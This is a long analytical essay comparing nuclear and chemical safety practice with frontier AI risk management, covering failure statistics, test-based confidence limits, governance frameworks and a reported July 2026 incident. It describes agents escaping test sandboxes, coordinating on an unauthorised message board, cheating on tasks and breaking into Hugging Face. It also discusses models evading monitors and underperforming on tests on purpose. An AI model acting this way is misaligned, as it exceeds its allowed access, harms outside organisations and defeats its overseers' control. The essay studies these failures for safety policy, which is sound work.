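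A stricter cut-off would therefore have made little difference. At Three Mile Island, someone needed to turn an existing analysis into instructions. EDF needed to ask which hazards could occur together. The planners at Buncefield needed the accident records of other depots. At West, the regulators needed a longer list of regulated chemicals or a general duty to assess whatever was on the site.

### Core melts per year of operation

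Core melts can be roughly counted because they are hard to hide, and regulators long kept them outside the design basis. Rasmussen's team had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years, judging by the number of plants in service, when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979. At the estimated rate, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%, so either the accident was bad luck or the true rate was higher.

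The accident-free years before 1979 were also weaker evidence of safety than people thought. Kemeny's panel described how, after years with no harm to the public, a belief that plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". But 400 reactor-years without a core melt are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per 130 reactor-years.

Later estimates were similar to Rasmussen's or lower. A 2003 study for the European Commission described one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years as a common result. In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute, the American industry's research body, estimated one in 50,000 for US plants.

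In April 2011, a few weeks after Fukushima, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, compared such figures with the actual operating record. He counted 11 reactors with serious core damage in about 14,400 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide, or about one per 1,300 reactor-years. That rate is 15 times the European figure and 38 times the American one.

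The main dispute about such counts is which reactors to include. In five of Cochran's 11 cases, the damage was light enough for the owner to repair and restart the reactor. Broad counts also include unusual designs, such as Fermi 1, the sodium-cooled reactor on Lake Erie whose fuel partly melted in 1966. Owners of modern water-cooled plants can reasonably say that they learn little about their own reactors from a sodium-cooled one. But an analyst who drops each design after it fails will always find that the remaining designs have a good record.

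People also disagree about whether Fukushima was one accident or three. Three cores melted, so someone estimating future harm should count three, while someone testing a calculated frequency has a better case for counting one, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns. These calculations usually cover each reactor alone, though, so they leave out the possibility that one cause will melt several cores.

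Cochran's timing raised his rate as well, because he counted just after an accident. Commercial reactors have since passed 20,000 reactor-years, apparently without another core melt. At Rasmussen's rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one on average:

| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate, in reactor-years | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Cochran's cases | 11 | 1 in 1,800 | About 1 in 100 million |
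| Only reactors that never ran again | 6 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.06% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |

The percentages assume independent accidents, so the top three rows exaggerate the conflict by counting Fukushima three times. Counting it once would still leave nine cases on Cochran's list, and the chance of that many would be about one in a million. The bottom row understates the conflict because it leaves out Chernobyl, a Soviet design, but keeps the operating years of every reactor of that type.

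The broad counts are therefore inconsistent with a rate of one in 20,000, while the narrowest count is compatible with it. The narrowest count fits one in 50,000 less well, with a chance of about 6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Electric Power Research Institute, whose estimate described American plants in 2008, after decades of improvements, rather than a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979 or a Japanese one in 2011.

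US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a core melt. This shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 1,500 reactor-years, which is too loose a limit to determine whether the improvements worked as well as the estimate implies.

The recorded frequency of accidents is likely to differ from the calculated one even if every calculation is right, because the calculation covers only the scenarios that analysts chose to include. In 1995 Sandia National Laboratories put the core-damage frequency of American reactors of the same General Electric types as those that later melted down at Fukushima between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million a year. Those figures came from plant owners' studies of failures that start inside the plant, and the NRC had put earthquakes and external floods into a separate programme. The NRC's 1975 study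 did cover outside hazards, but it conceded that there was "no way of proving" it had considered every accident sequence that mattered.

### The exclusions that never went wrong

This history includes the four accidents above because they happened. Nobody keeps a list of excluded scenarios that never occurred, so these cases can't show what share of exclusions were mistakes.

They can't even show that mistakes are common. Suppose regulators exclude 1,000 scenarios. They are right about 990 of them, each of which has a frequency of one in a million per year, and badly wrong about ten, which really occur once in 1,000 years each. The expected number of accidents per year is:

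990 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.001 from the sound exclusions

10 × 10⁻³ = 0.01 from the mistaken ones

Ten of every 11 accidents would come from mistaken exclusions even though 99% of exclusions were sound, so someone who studied only the accidents would find bad estimates in nearly all of them. For the same reason, the lack of a well-estimated but unlucky exclusion among the four cases is weak evidence of how well regulators usually estimate.

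Histories of accidents also leave out near misses such as the earthquakes at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna. The flood at Le Blayais is a partial exception. It damaged no fuel, but people remember it because the water reached the pumps.

A fairer test would list every scenario excluded in a set of old safety reports and follow them all, whether or not anything happened. The French review after Le Blayais came near this for one hazard, because it covered all 19 nuclear sites, not only the one that had flooded. Vial and Rebour report that at ten of them, a dam failure, a river flood or a combination of tide, surge and waves could flood the ground around the reactor buildings. The engineers were applying stricter rules than the original designers had, so the ten sites had not necessarily broken the old ones. But most of the ten had not had a flood that drew attention to the problem.

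## Whether AI risks can be judged unlikely on present evidence

Analysts could check calculated core-melt rates, at least roughly, against thousands of reactor-years of operation. Frontier AI has no comparable record. A developer that wants to exclude a risk as too unlikely has to rely on tests of its models and on arguments about how the harm would happen. Supporters and critics of exclusion by stated criteria disagree about whether that evidence is good enough.

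*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the demanding limits set in other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The paper calls AI risk estimates "highly unreliable" and advises against letting any such limit decide by itself whether a company trains or releases a model.

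### What a reactor estimate relies on

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the conditions that let an engineer estimate that a cooling pipe will break once in a million years: the plant changes slowly, metallurgists know how steel cracks, other plants have kept records of failed parts, and a pipe cannot seek out ways to fail.

AI models change much faster than reactors. OpenAI published its ratings of the GPT-5.6 series in July 2026 and released a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In one test, models could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving their assigned task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A company that had measured only the older model could not have predicted this improvement, and an equally large change for the worse would be just as hard to predict.

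The risk can also change during a single task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a judgement made at the start of a test. An agent that works for days may find a password or a new tool on the second day. Alabi thinks each such change should prompt a fresh assessment of what the agent can do. British plant owners must also review their safety cases, but with years between reviews.

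Safety also depends on where people use a system. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft. A company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to run a chemical plant, so it struggles with even the early steps of an ordinary safety analysis, such as describing the system's surroundings and listing the hazards.

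Developers also understand their models less well than engineers understand steel. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody designs a model's internal workings part by part. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Developers know from experience that more data and computing power produce a more capable model, but they often can't predict which abilities will appear. OpenAI now runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it works, which help staff catch bad behaviour but not predict how often it will occur.

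Analysts can't build a fault tree for the model itself because it has no parts that engineers can test separately, but they can build one for the safeguards around it. Suppose a model tries to escape its sandbox in one run out of 100, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and the monitoring misses one escape in 100. If these chances are independent, an undetected escape happens once in a million runs. But a model skilled enough to break the sandbox is probably also better at evading the monitoring, which would make its skill a common cause of both failures. If the monitoring misses half of those escapes, the rate rises 50-fold, to one in 20,000 runs.

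Unlike reactor parts, AI agents can also respond to a fix by finding a way around it. In early July, OpenAI's security staff closed one route that agents had used to get past its controls and rebuilt the affected service, but agents had unauthorised internet access again by 8 July. People who misuse a model can persist in the same way. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.915²⁰) of getting through at least once, and someone who learned from each refusal would do better. OpenAI therefore adds other layers of protection, including classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

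Some AI risks come closer to meeting the conditions for exclusion because the main obstacle to harm lies outside the model. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Fissile material is so hard to get that an analyst can judge this risk unlikely without predicting how the next model will behave. Hacking has no such obstacle, and persuasion has little beyond people's resistance to changing their minds.

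### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The same rule gave the upper limit on the frequency of large pipe breaks after 20,000 reactor-years without one.

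| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Unlike reactor owners, AI developers can run many tests in parallel instead of waiting for operating experience to build up. Three million short tests at a dollar each would cost $3 million, but long hacking tasks cost far more.

The number of tests still becomes a problem when a company wants a yearly limit on disasters. If people give a model 100 million tasks a year, keeping the yearly chance of disaster below one in a million requires a rate below one in 100 trillion per task. Confirming that would take 300 trillion tests without a failure. Most failures would do little harm. If only one in 100,000 failures led to disaster, three billion tests would be enough, but someone would have to justify that fraction.

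OpenAI announced that Astra had made no attempts to attack the surrounding systems, but did not give the number of runs. Even a few would show a real improvement, since a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% rate would get through ten runs without an attempt only about once in 3,700 tries. But even after 300 clean runs, a rate of 1% would still be plausible, which is 10,000 times a one-in-a-million limit. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of a coding tool. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still received some flags, the simulation could not support the claim that such behaviour is negligible.

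The rule also requires the tests to resemble real use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. An absence of attacks in that setting would therefore have been very little evidence of how the model would behave in the company's internal tests, which ran without those protections.

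The choice of tasks also made a large difference. The internal tests used 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A developer who had tested agents only on solved tasks could have recorded thousands of uneventful runs and missed most of the problem.

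The message board also undermines the assumption that the runs were independent. OpenAI had meant many of them to be separate, but an agent that found a flaw could tell the others. A thousand runs that share discoveries are closer to one trial than to a thousand. The highest plausible failure rate is 0.3% after a thousand independent trials without a failure, but 95% after only one.

The rule fails more seriously when a model behaves differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted, so regulators would have learned nothing new by repeating it. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 999 tests in every 1,000. Only 3,000 of three million clean tests then show how it behaves outside testing, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from one in a million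 to one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the record sets no limit on that rate. A developer usually can't tell which tests a model has recognised, so it can't correct the estimate this way.

OpenAI has evidence that its models could fake good test scores. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. But the testers had asked for the evasion, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. These results don't suggest that Astra faked its good scores, but a good score is no longer enough to rule that out.

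*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 critique of AI safety cases, raises a related objection. Much of the work it reviews treats a model as safe because its developer finds no problems when it is ready for release. It contrasts this with aerospace, where an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument. The critique also mentions a training method that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research used to reduce scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. That reduction is useful, but a residual risk just below 1% would still be nearly 10,000 times a one-in-a-million cut-off.

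### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how good its models had become at cyberattacks. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have, to see the most they could do, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. Agents found flaws in a service the sandboxes shared, reached the internet, helped one another across separate runs and broke into Hugging Face. Many were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks by finding the answers elsewhere. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

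OpenAI was already screening its work by risk. It monitored models that its staff used and its most advanced training runs, which OpenAI "considered the highest-risk workloads", but not every run that used tools. It did not monitor these tests because it had underestimated the model. Regulators make the same kind of judgement when they leave an accident out of the design basis, although OpenAI did not quantify its judgement.

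Some evidence against the judgement was available before the break-in. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what that meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Before Three Mile Island, a warning at Babcock & Wilcox about operators turning off the emergency cooling also failed to reach the people who needed it. Critchley's advice to watch minor faults instead of refining the probability of a rare disaster would have been useful in both cases.

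Pre-release tests also missed new kinds of failure in an OpenAI model trained to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, reports that limited use inside the company revealed these failures and that the company paused access.

A defender of exclusion can reply that OpenAI had adequate safeguards and merely failed to switch them on. OpenAI's later tests support this, since the company estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the investigators had improved their monitoring using what they learned from the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic about unfamiliar attacks. The reply is also a better argument for monitoring every run than for guessing which runs are safe enough to leave out.

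The Next Web reported that three of Anthropic's Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. METR's list names twelve developers with safety policies. If two of the twelve had such an incident in one year, the rate is about one in six per developer per year, far above any nuclear cut-off. This rate covers only break-ins that somebody noticed. The incidents show that two leading developers misjudged what their models would do in a test, but they don't show that a disaster is likely, because none came near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

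People also disagreed about how capable the model behind the July attack was. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project both told Nolan that the model seemed to meet this definition. Its attack fits the second criterion fairly well if Hugging Face counts as a well-protected target. OpenAI did not designate any model Critical until Astra.

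OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that models had become capable in so many areas that a developer could lose track of one (Fortune, *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative of the*, 2026).

OpenAI handled Astra, which had no part in the break-in, differently. It tightened its controls in August, more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating, because it could not "rule out" Critical capability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

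A regulator who excludes an accident needs some reason to think it unlikely. In that August decision, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof by treating the capability as present until it could show otherwise. OpenAI did not have to estimate how often an attack would occur, but it did need a capability test that Astra could not deliberately fail. The evidence that Astra can hide its abilities when told to is therefore a problem for this approach too.

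### Planning for an attacker

Nuclear security planners already have to account for intelligent opponents. *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2011), a US National Research Council review of security at nuclear weapons sites, found no sound basis for listing the strategies a creative attacker might use "or the probabilities associated with them". It therefore recommended structured thinking about weaknesses over more precise risk estimates.

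For power reactors, the NRC uses a design-basis threat, which its *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of an adversary that a security system must protect against. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* explains that it specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and that the details are classified. Plant owners must defend against such a group "with high assurance" (NRC, 2007). They have to assume that the attackers will come, regardless of how likely an attack is, and the NRC tests the guards with mock attacks.

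The design-basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979, and the NRC revises it as threats change. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the 2007 version added attacks by boat and over the internet, and attackers "willing to kill or be killed". It did not add attacks from the air, which the NRC left to other federal agencies. Critics have also wanted plant owners to prepare for larger groups of attackers. A design-basis threat therefore also excludes scenarios, but by the attacker's strength rather than by frequency.

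This is a closer precedent for many AI risks than the design-basis accident. Developers' threat models already describe attackers. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons, for example, concerns help for a novice. The same method can treat the model itself as the attacker. A developer would assume that the model will try to escape, can work for days, cooperates with copies of itself and knows about the monitoring, and would then have to show that the containment holds. OpenAI has started using its models to run continuous simulated attacks on its research environment, which is closer to the NRC's mock attacks than an ordinary benchmark is.

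The method could also cover persuasion. A company could assume that a well-funded political group with thousands of accounts is running an AI-driven campaign, and show how quickly its own staff would detect it, rather than estimate how likely such a campaign is to change an election. An outsider could judge whether that attacker was realistic without agreeing with the company on how much damage propaganda does.

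Deciding what abilities to assume in an attacker is harder for AI, though. Intelligence agencies can study terrorist groups, whose weapons and training usually change over years, and the NRC reviews the threat annually. A new AI model may gain a dangerous skill between one release and the next. If OpenAI had based its assumed attacker on its estimate of the model's abilities in June, the containment could have met the standard and still failed in July. A useful design-basis threat would have to assume more skill than the tests had found, and someone would have to decide how much more.

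A design-basis threat also covers only deliberate harm. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) noted the same limit in a proposal to catalogue the methods attackers use against AI models and with their help. They recommended using the catalogue alongside approaches that organise safety work by function or by stage of development. The catalogue would not cover a model that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose by mistake, because no attacker would be involved.

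### Evidence that does not need a frequency

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed worst cases. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however reliable the engine is. Banks must show they could survive a severe recession chosen by their regulators.

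The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which keeps submarine hulls watertight, certifies a submarine only on evidence that somebody can verify, such as measurements of the hull's strength and records of where its materials came from. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers do use rough probabilities to improve designs against new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries. An AI developer could likewise use uncertain estimates to decide where to add protection, but not to justify leaving it out.

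Choosing fixed worst cases for AI is difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby describe design-basis events as bounding events, such as the largest credible tsunami. They doubt anyone could draw up a list that covers AI harms adequately, because the harms vary in so many ways. Touzet and colleagues call a finite list "unworkable" for advanced AI at present. A general-purpose model has too many uses, new abilities appear without warning, models find ways around rules, and nobody can safely stage some of the worst outcomes as a test.

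For the gravest harms, Touzet and colleagues would require proof that the harm cannot happen, which would need new kinds of AI that engineers can verify mathematically. The precedent they cite from other industries is weaker than they suggest. The take-off rule guarantees that an aircraft can survive one failed engine, not that it will never crash. No current frontier model could meet a requirement to prove catastrophe impossible, and Touzet and colleagues accept that nobody can yet supply such proofs.

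Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure that developers could adopt sooner, which is to add a simple component to check a complicated one that engineers can't verify. A reactor's protection system watches a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave a safe range, without needing to know everything happening in the core. For AI, the equivalent might be a device that cuts a model's network connection when traffic passes a set limit. Engineers could test such a device thoroughly because it would do so little. A monitor that is itself an AI model is more flexible but brings back the uncertainty. Ordinary software can have flaws too, and in July the agents got out through flaws in ordinary supporting software.

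They also want developers to plan how to recover from threats beyond the design basis, including ones that experts have dismissed as incredible. They warn against looking only at the worst cases, since a small harm can become intolerable when a system used by millions of people repeats it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends collecting evidence throughout a model's development. For biological weapons, a developer would record what dangerous material it removed from the training data, how it trained the model to refuse requests, what safeguards it added afterwards and what risk remained. An auditor could check each step. This evidence would not show how often harm would occur, and according to the critique, many quantitative methods from safety engineering are unlikely to work for frontier AI.

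Koessler and colleagues still want companies to make numerical estimates. They suggest that a company start from a level of risk that society would accept and work out the capability at which a model would exceed it without further safeguards. The company would then act mainly on capability, which is easier to test than risk. They acknowledge that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. That incentive would be much weaker if companies could use estimates only to add safeguards, because a low estimate would no longer reduce the safeguards required.

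## Who draws the line, and what reopens it

The estimates behind an exclusion can go out of date, and the people who made them may not want to revisit them. An engineer might therefore accept a regulator's decision to leave out a rare flood but reject the same decision, based on the same numbers, from the plant's owner. Nuclear and chemical regulators have some power to challenge exclusions, and their rules set review dates. AI developers have kept most of that power for themselves.

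### The power to refuse

An American power reactor needs an NRC licence to run, so its owner has to persuade the agency before leaving a scenario out. The NRC can also act after the plant opens. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors in the eastern states to shut down, even though no earthquake had happened, because a computer program had miscalculated the forces an earthquake would put on their pipes.

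An owner who discovers that a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety must also call the NRC within eight hours and follow up in writing. The regulator can therefore learn of an omitted scenario without an accident. TEPCO, by contrast, kept its 15.7-metre tsunami calculation for almost three years before reporting it.

American chemical plants need no such licence. OSHA can inspect them and fine their owners, but it doesn't approve a hazard analysis before production starts. Under stricter European Union rules, owners of the larger sites must send the authorities a safety report, and the authorities must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

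### Reviews every five or ten years

The IAEA recommends a full safety review of each nuclear plant about every ten years, and EU law requires one at least that often. The owner compares the plant with current standards, not those in force when it opened. The IAEA's guidance covers 14 subjects, including floods and other hazards, the state of the equipment, experience at other plants and new research.

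The United States has no such review. The NRC relies on continuous inspection and rule changes. When an owner applies to run a reactor beyond its original 40 years, the agency mainly examines how the equipment is ageing, not whether the original list of accidents was right. After Fukushima, an NRC task force recommended that owners confirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The NRC instead had its staff collect new information on hazards and decide when to act on it.

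When a chemical company revalidates its hazard analysis every five years, a team has to check that the analysis still matches the plant. But a team that uses the same rules for dropping scenarios will probably drop the same ones again, as happened for years at the company H2tools described. EU rules require owners of the larger sites to review their safety reports sooner if new facts or technical knowledge justify it.

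A review helps only if somebody raises the omitted scenario. In February 2011, a month before the tsunami, Japan's regulator approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi.

### Why American regulators must justify new demands

A backfit is a change that a regulator requires at a plant it has already approved. Under the NRC's backfit rule, the agency must show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip this test only if the plant breaks an existing requirement or the change is necessary for adequate protection.

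The rule has a reasonable purpose. Owners invest billions of dollars on the basis of a licence, and without some limit, requirements can pile up as the pipe snubbers did in the 1980s. But the rule makes exclusions hard to reverse. The NRC's guidelines for these analyses generally stop a proposal that would reduce the frequency of core damage by less than one in 100,000 per reactor-year. If analysts have estimated a scenario at one in a million, eliminating it would achieve only a tenth of that reduction. The low estimate that kept the scenario out of the design basis therefore generally blocks later proposals to protect against it.

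New evidence can raise the estimate, but somebody has to collect it. The NRC can require plant owners to supply information, as it did about floods and earthquakes after Fukushima, though it usually has to justify the burden of these requests too.

British law puts the burden on the owner, who must reduce risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a change would cost $10 million and prevent harm worth $4 million. The NRC could not require it as a cost-justified backfit. At the inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested that for high risks to the public, an owner should spend up to ten times the benefit. By that standard, the owner would have to make the $10 million change, because the limit would be $40 million.

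President Trump's May 2025 order moved the United States further in the opposite direction by requiring the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding design changes once a reactor is under construction.

### How OpenAI revised its list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI called these a minimal set of "tripwires", said the list was almost certainly incomplete and promised to assess continually whether to add to it. It made its Preparedness team responsible for looking for unknown risks and proposing new categories, and asked the team for a monthly report.

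A sample scorecard in the document rated "unknown unknowns" as "low". The ratings were only illustrative, but it is hard to see what evidence could support a real rating. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category has the same problem, because it always shows zero accidents.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, made the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appointed, made recommendations but could not block a decision. The leadership could also act without consulting the group, and the board could reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI illustrated the process with an imaginary model rated High for persuasion, a risk category that OpenAI dropped 16 months later.

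In the April 2025 version, OpenAI replaced the promise of continual assessment with a commitment to review its Tracked Categories "periodically", with no set interval, or when it learned significant new information. It also weakened its 2023 commitment to have independent third parties audit its evaluations, promising instead to work with outside testers if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and "when available and feasible".

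OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, apparently without having published a new version. By then the company had tightened its security and monitoring, which was much of what an update would have been for, but outsiders still had no revised document to hold it to.

| Date | What OpenAI published | Effect on the list of risks |
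|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First Preparedness Framework | Four categories, including persuasion |
| April 2025 | Second version, with five criteria | Persuasion dropped, nuclear weapons and self-replication moved to research |
| May 2026 | Frontier Governance Framework | Manipulation and loss of control covered in a separate legal document |
| August 2026 | Statement on pacing development | None |
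| September 2026 | Guidelines on safety cases | None |
| November 2026 | Account of risk management from training to release | None |

In its August statement, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. It promised to combine its new safeguards across training and release and to involve outside organisations. These plans are more about how to control models than which harms to consider, and OpenAI did not mention reconsidering persuasion.

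It is less clear who now does the Preparedness team's original job. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that the Financial Times had described the team as disbanded in July, and that OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. If nobody is assigned to propose new categories, a risk may stay off the list without anyone deciding to exclude it.

### When the same people set the release date

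OpenAI's leaders decide which risks to cover, whether a model has reached a threshold and when to release it. Fortune (2026) asked the company in July whether the models that broke into Hugging Face met its definition of Critical. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and oversight from its board's Safety and Security Committee.

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

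David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn and called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. If he is right, a longer list of risks would not be enough. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress eventually split it.

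OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the unusual power to require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the terms that provide for this in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose a restructuring that gave OpenAI's business a new corporate form under its nonprofit parent. If the committee were persuaded that an excluded risk mattered, it could therefore act without waiting for anyone to put that risk back on the list. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group concerned with the restructuring, argues that the commitments cover the kinds of decisions that led to the July break-in, such as how to supervise an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing. But the committee's members come from the board of OpenAI's parent organisation, so it is less independent than a regulator.

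### The safety-case guidelines

In its September guidelines for frontier training runs, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The team responsible for a training run writes an argument covering how it trains the model to behave as intended, isolates the model and monitors it. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond.

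Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Under the 2023 arrangement, the advisory group could not stop anything. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Two provisions could reopen a decision after training has started. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should begin a plan to pause all the affected runs. Similarly, a discovery is enough to trigger nuclear plant owners' duty to report an unanalysed condition.

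The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors and the Safety and Security Committee should have enough access to check the argument, but outside auditors do not have a vote. The dissenter may also consider only the three technical subjects and never ask whether the company has left out a type of harm. A safety case for a training run could show convincingly that the model will not escape, but leave out what a political campaign might do with it after release.

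By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and then to public release.

### What the law allows authorities to do

A developer that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice would break its commitment if it left one of the four named risks, such as harmful manipulation, out of its risk assessment. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the AI Act still requires it to assess systemic risks from its most capable models. Meta has to show by other means that it complies.

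The Act lets the European Commission, whose enforcement powers over these models were due to start in August 2026, take several steps:

- It can request documents and information, and test the model itself.
- If its tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards.
- It can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the EU market.
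- It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risk, including one the developer left out. But the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Commission has to find the problem and substantiate its concern, much as the NRC has to justify a backfit, but the NRC first had the chance to refuse a licence.

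Signatories decide for themselves whether a risk other than the four named in the Code is systemic. The Commission could challenge a developer's conclusion, but it would have to argue that the risk met the Act's definition.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives the state less power over omissions. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, review it at least yearly and explain material changes within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish an adequate framework, violates it or makes false statements about its risks.

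The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and its cause. An incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An influence campaign that people run with a model's help would normally fall outside that list, so the attorney general could not object if a developer ignored it. The law also does not let the state add a category to a company's framework or stop a release.

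A developer can violate its own framework only by breaking a commitment it wrote there, so it has a reason to promise little beyond the legal minimum. But if the framework is vague, the attorney general may argue that it does not meet that minimum.

| Authority | Can it refuse permission to start? | What can it do about an omitted risk? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Yes | Order a shutdown or a change, but it must justify most changes |
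| OSHA | No | Fine the company and require it to correct its hazard analysis |
| European Commission | No | Test the model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, impose fines |
| California's attorney general | No | Sue if the omission breaks the law or the company's own framework |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | It can halt a release | Require safeguards whatever the company's thresholds allow |

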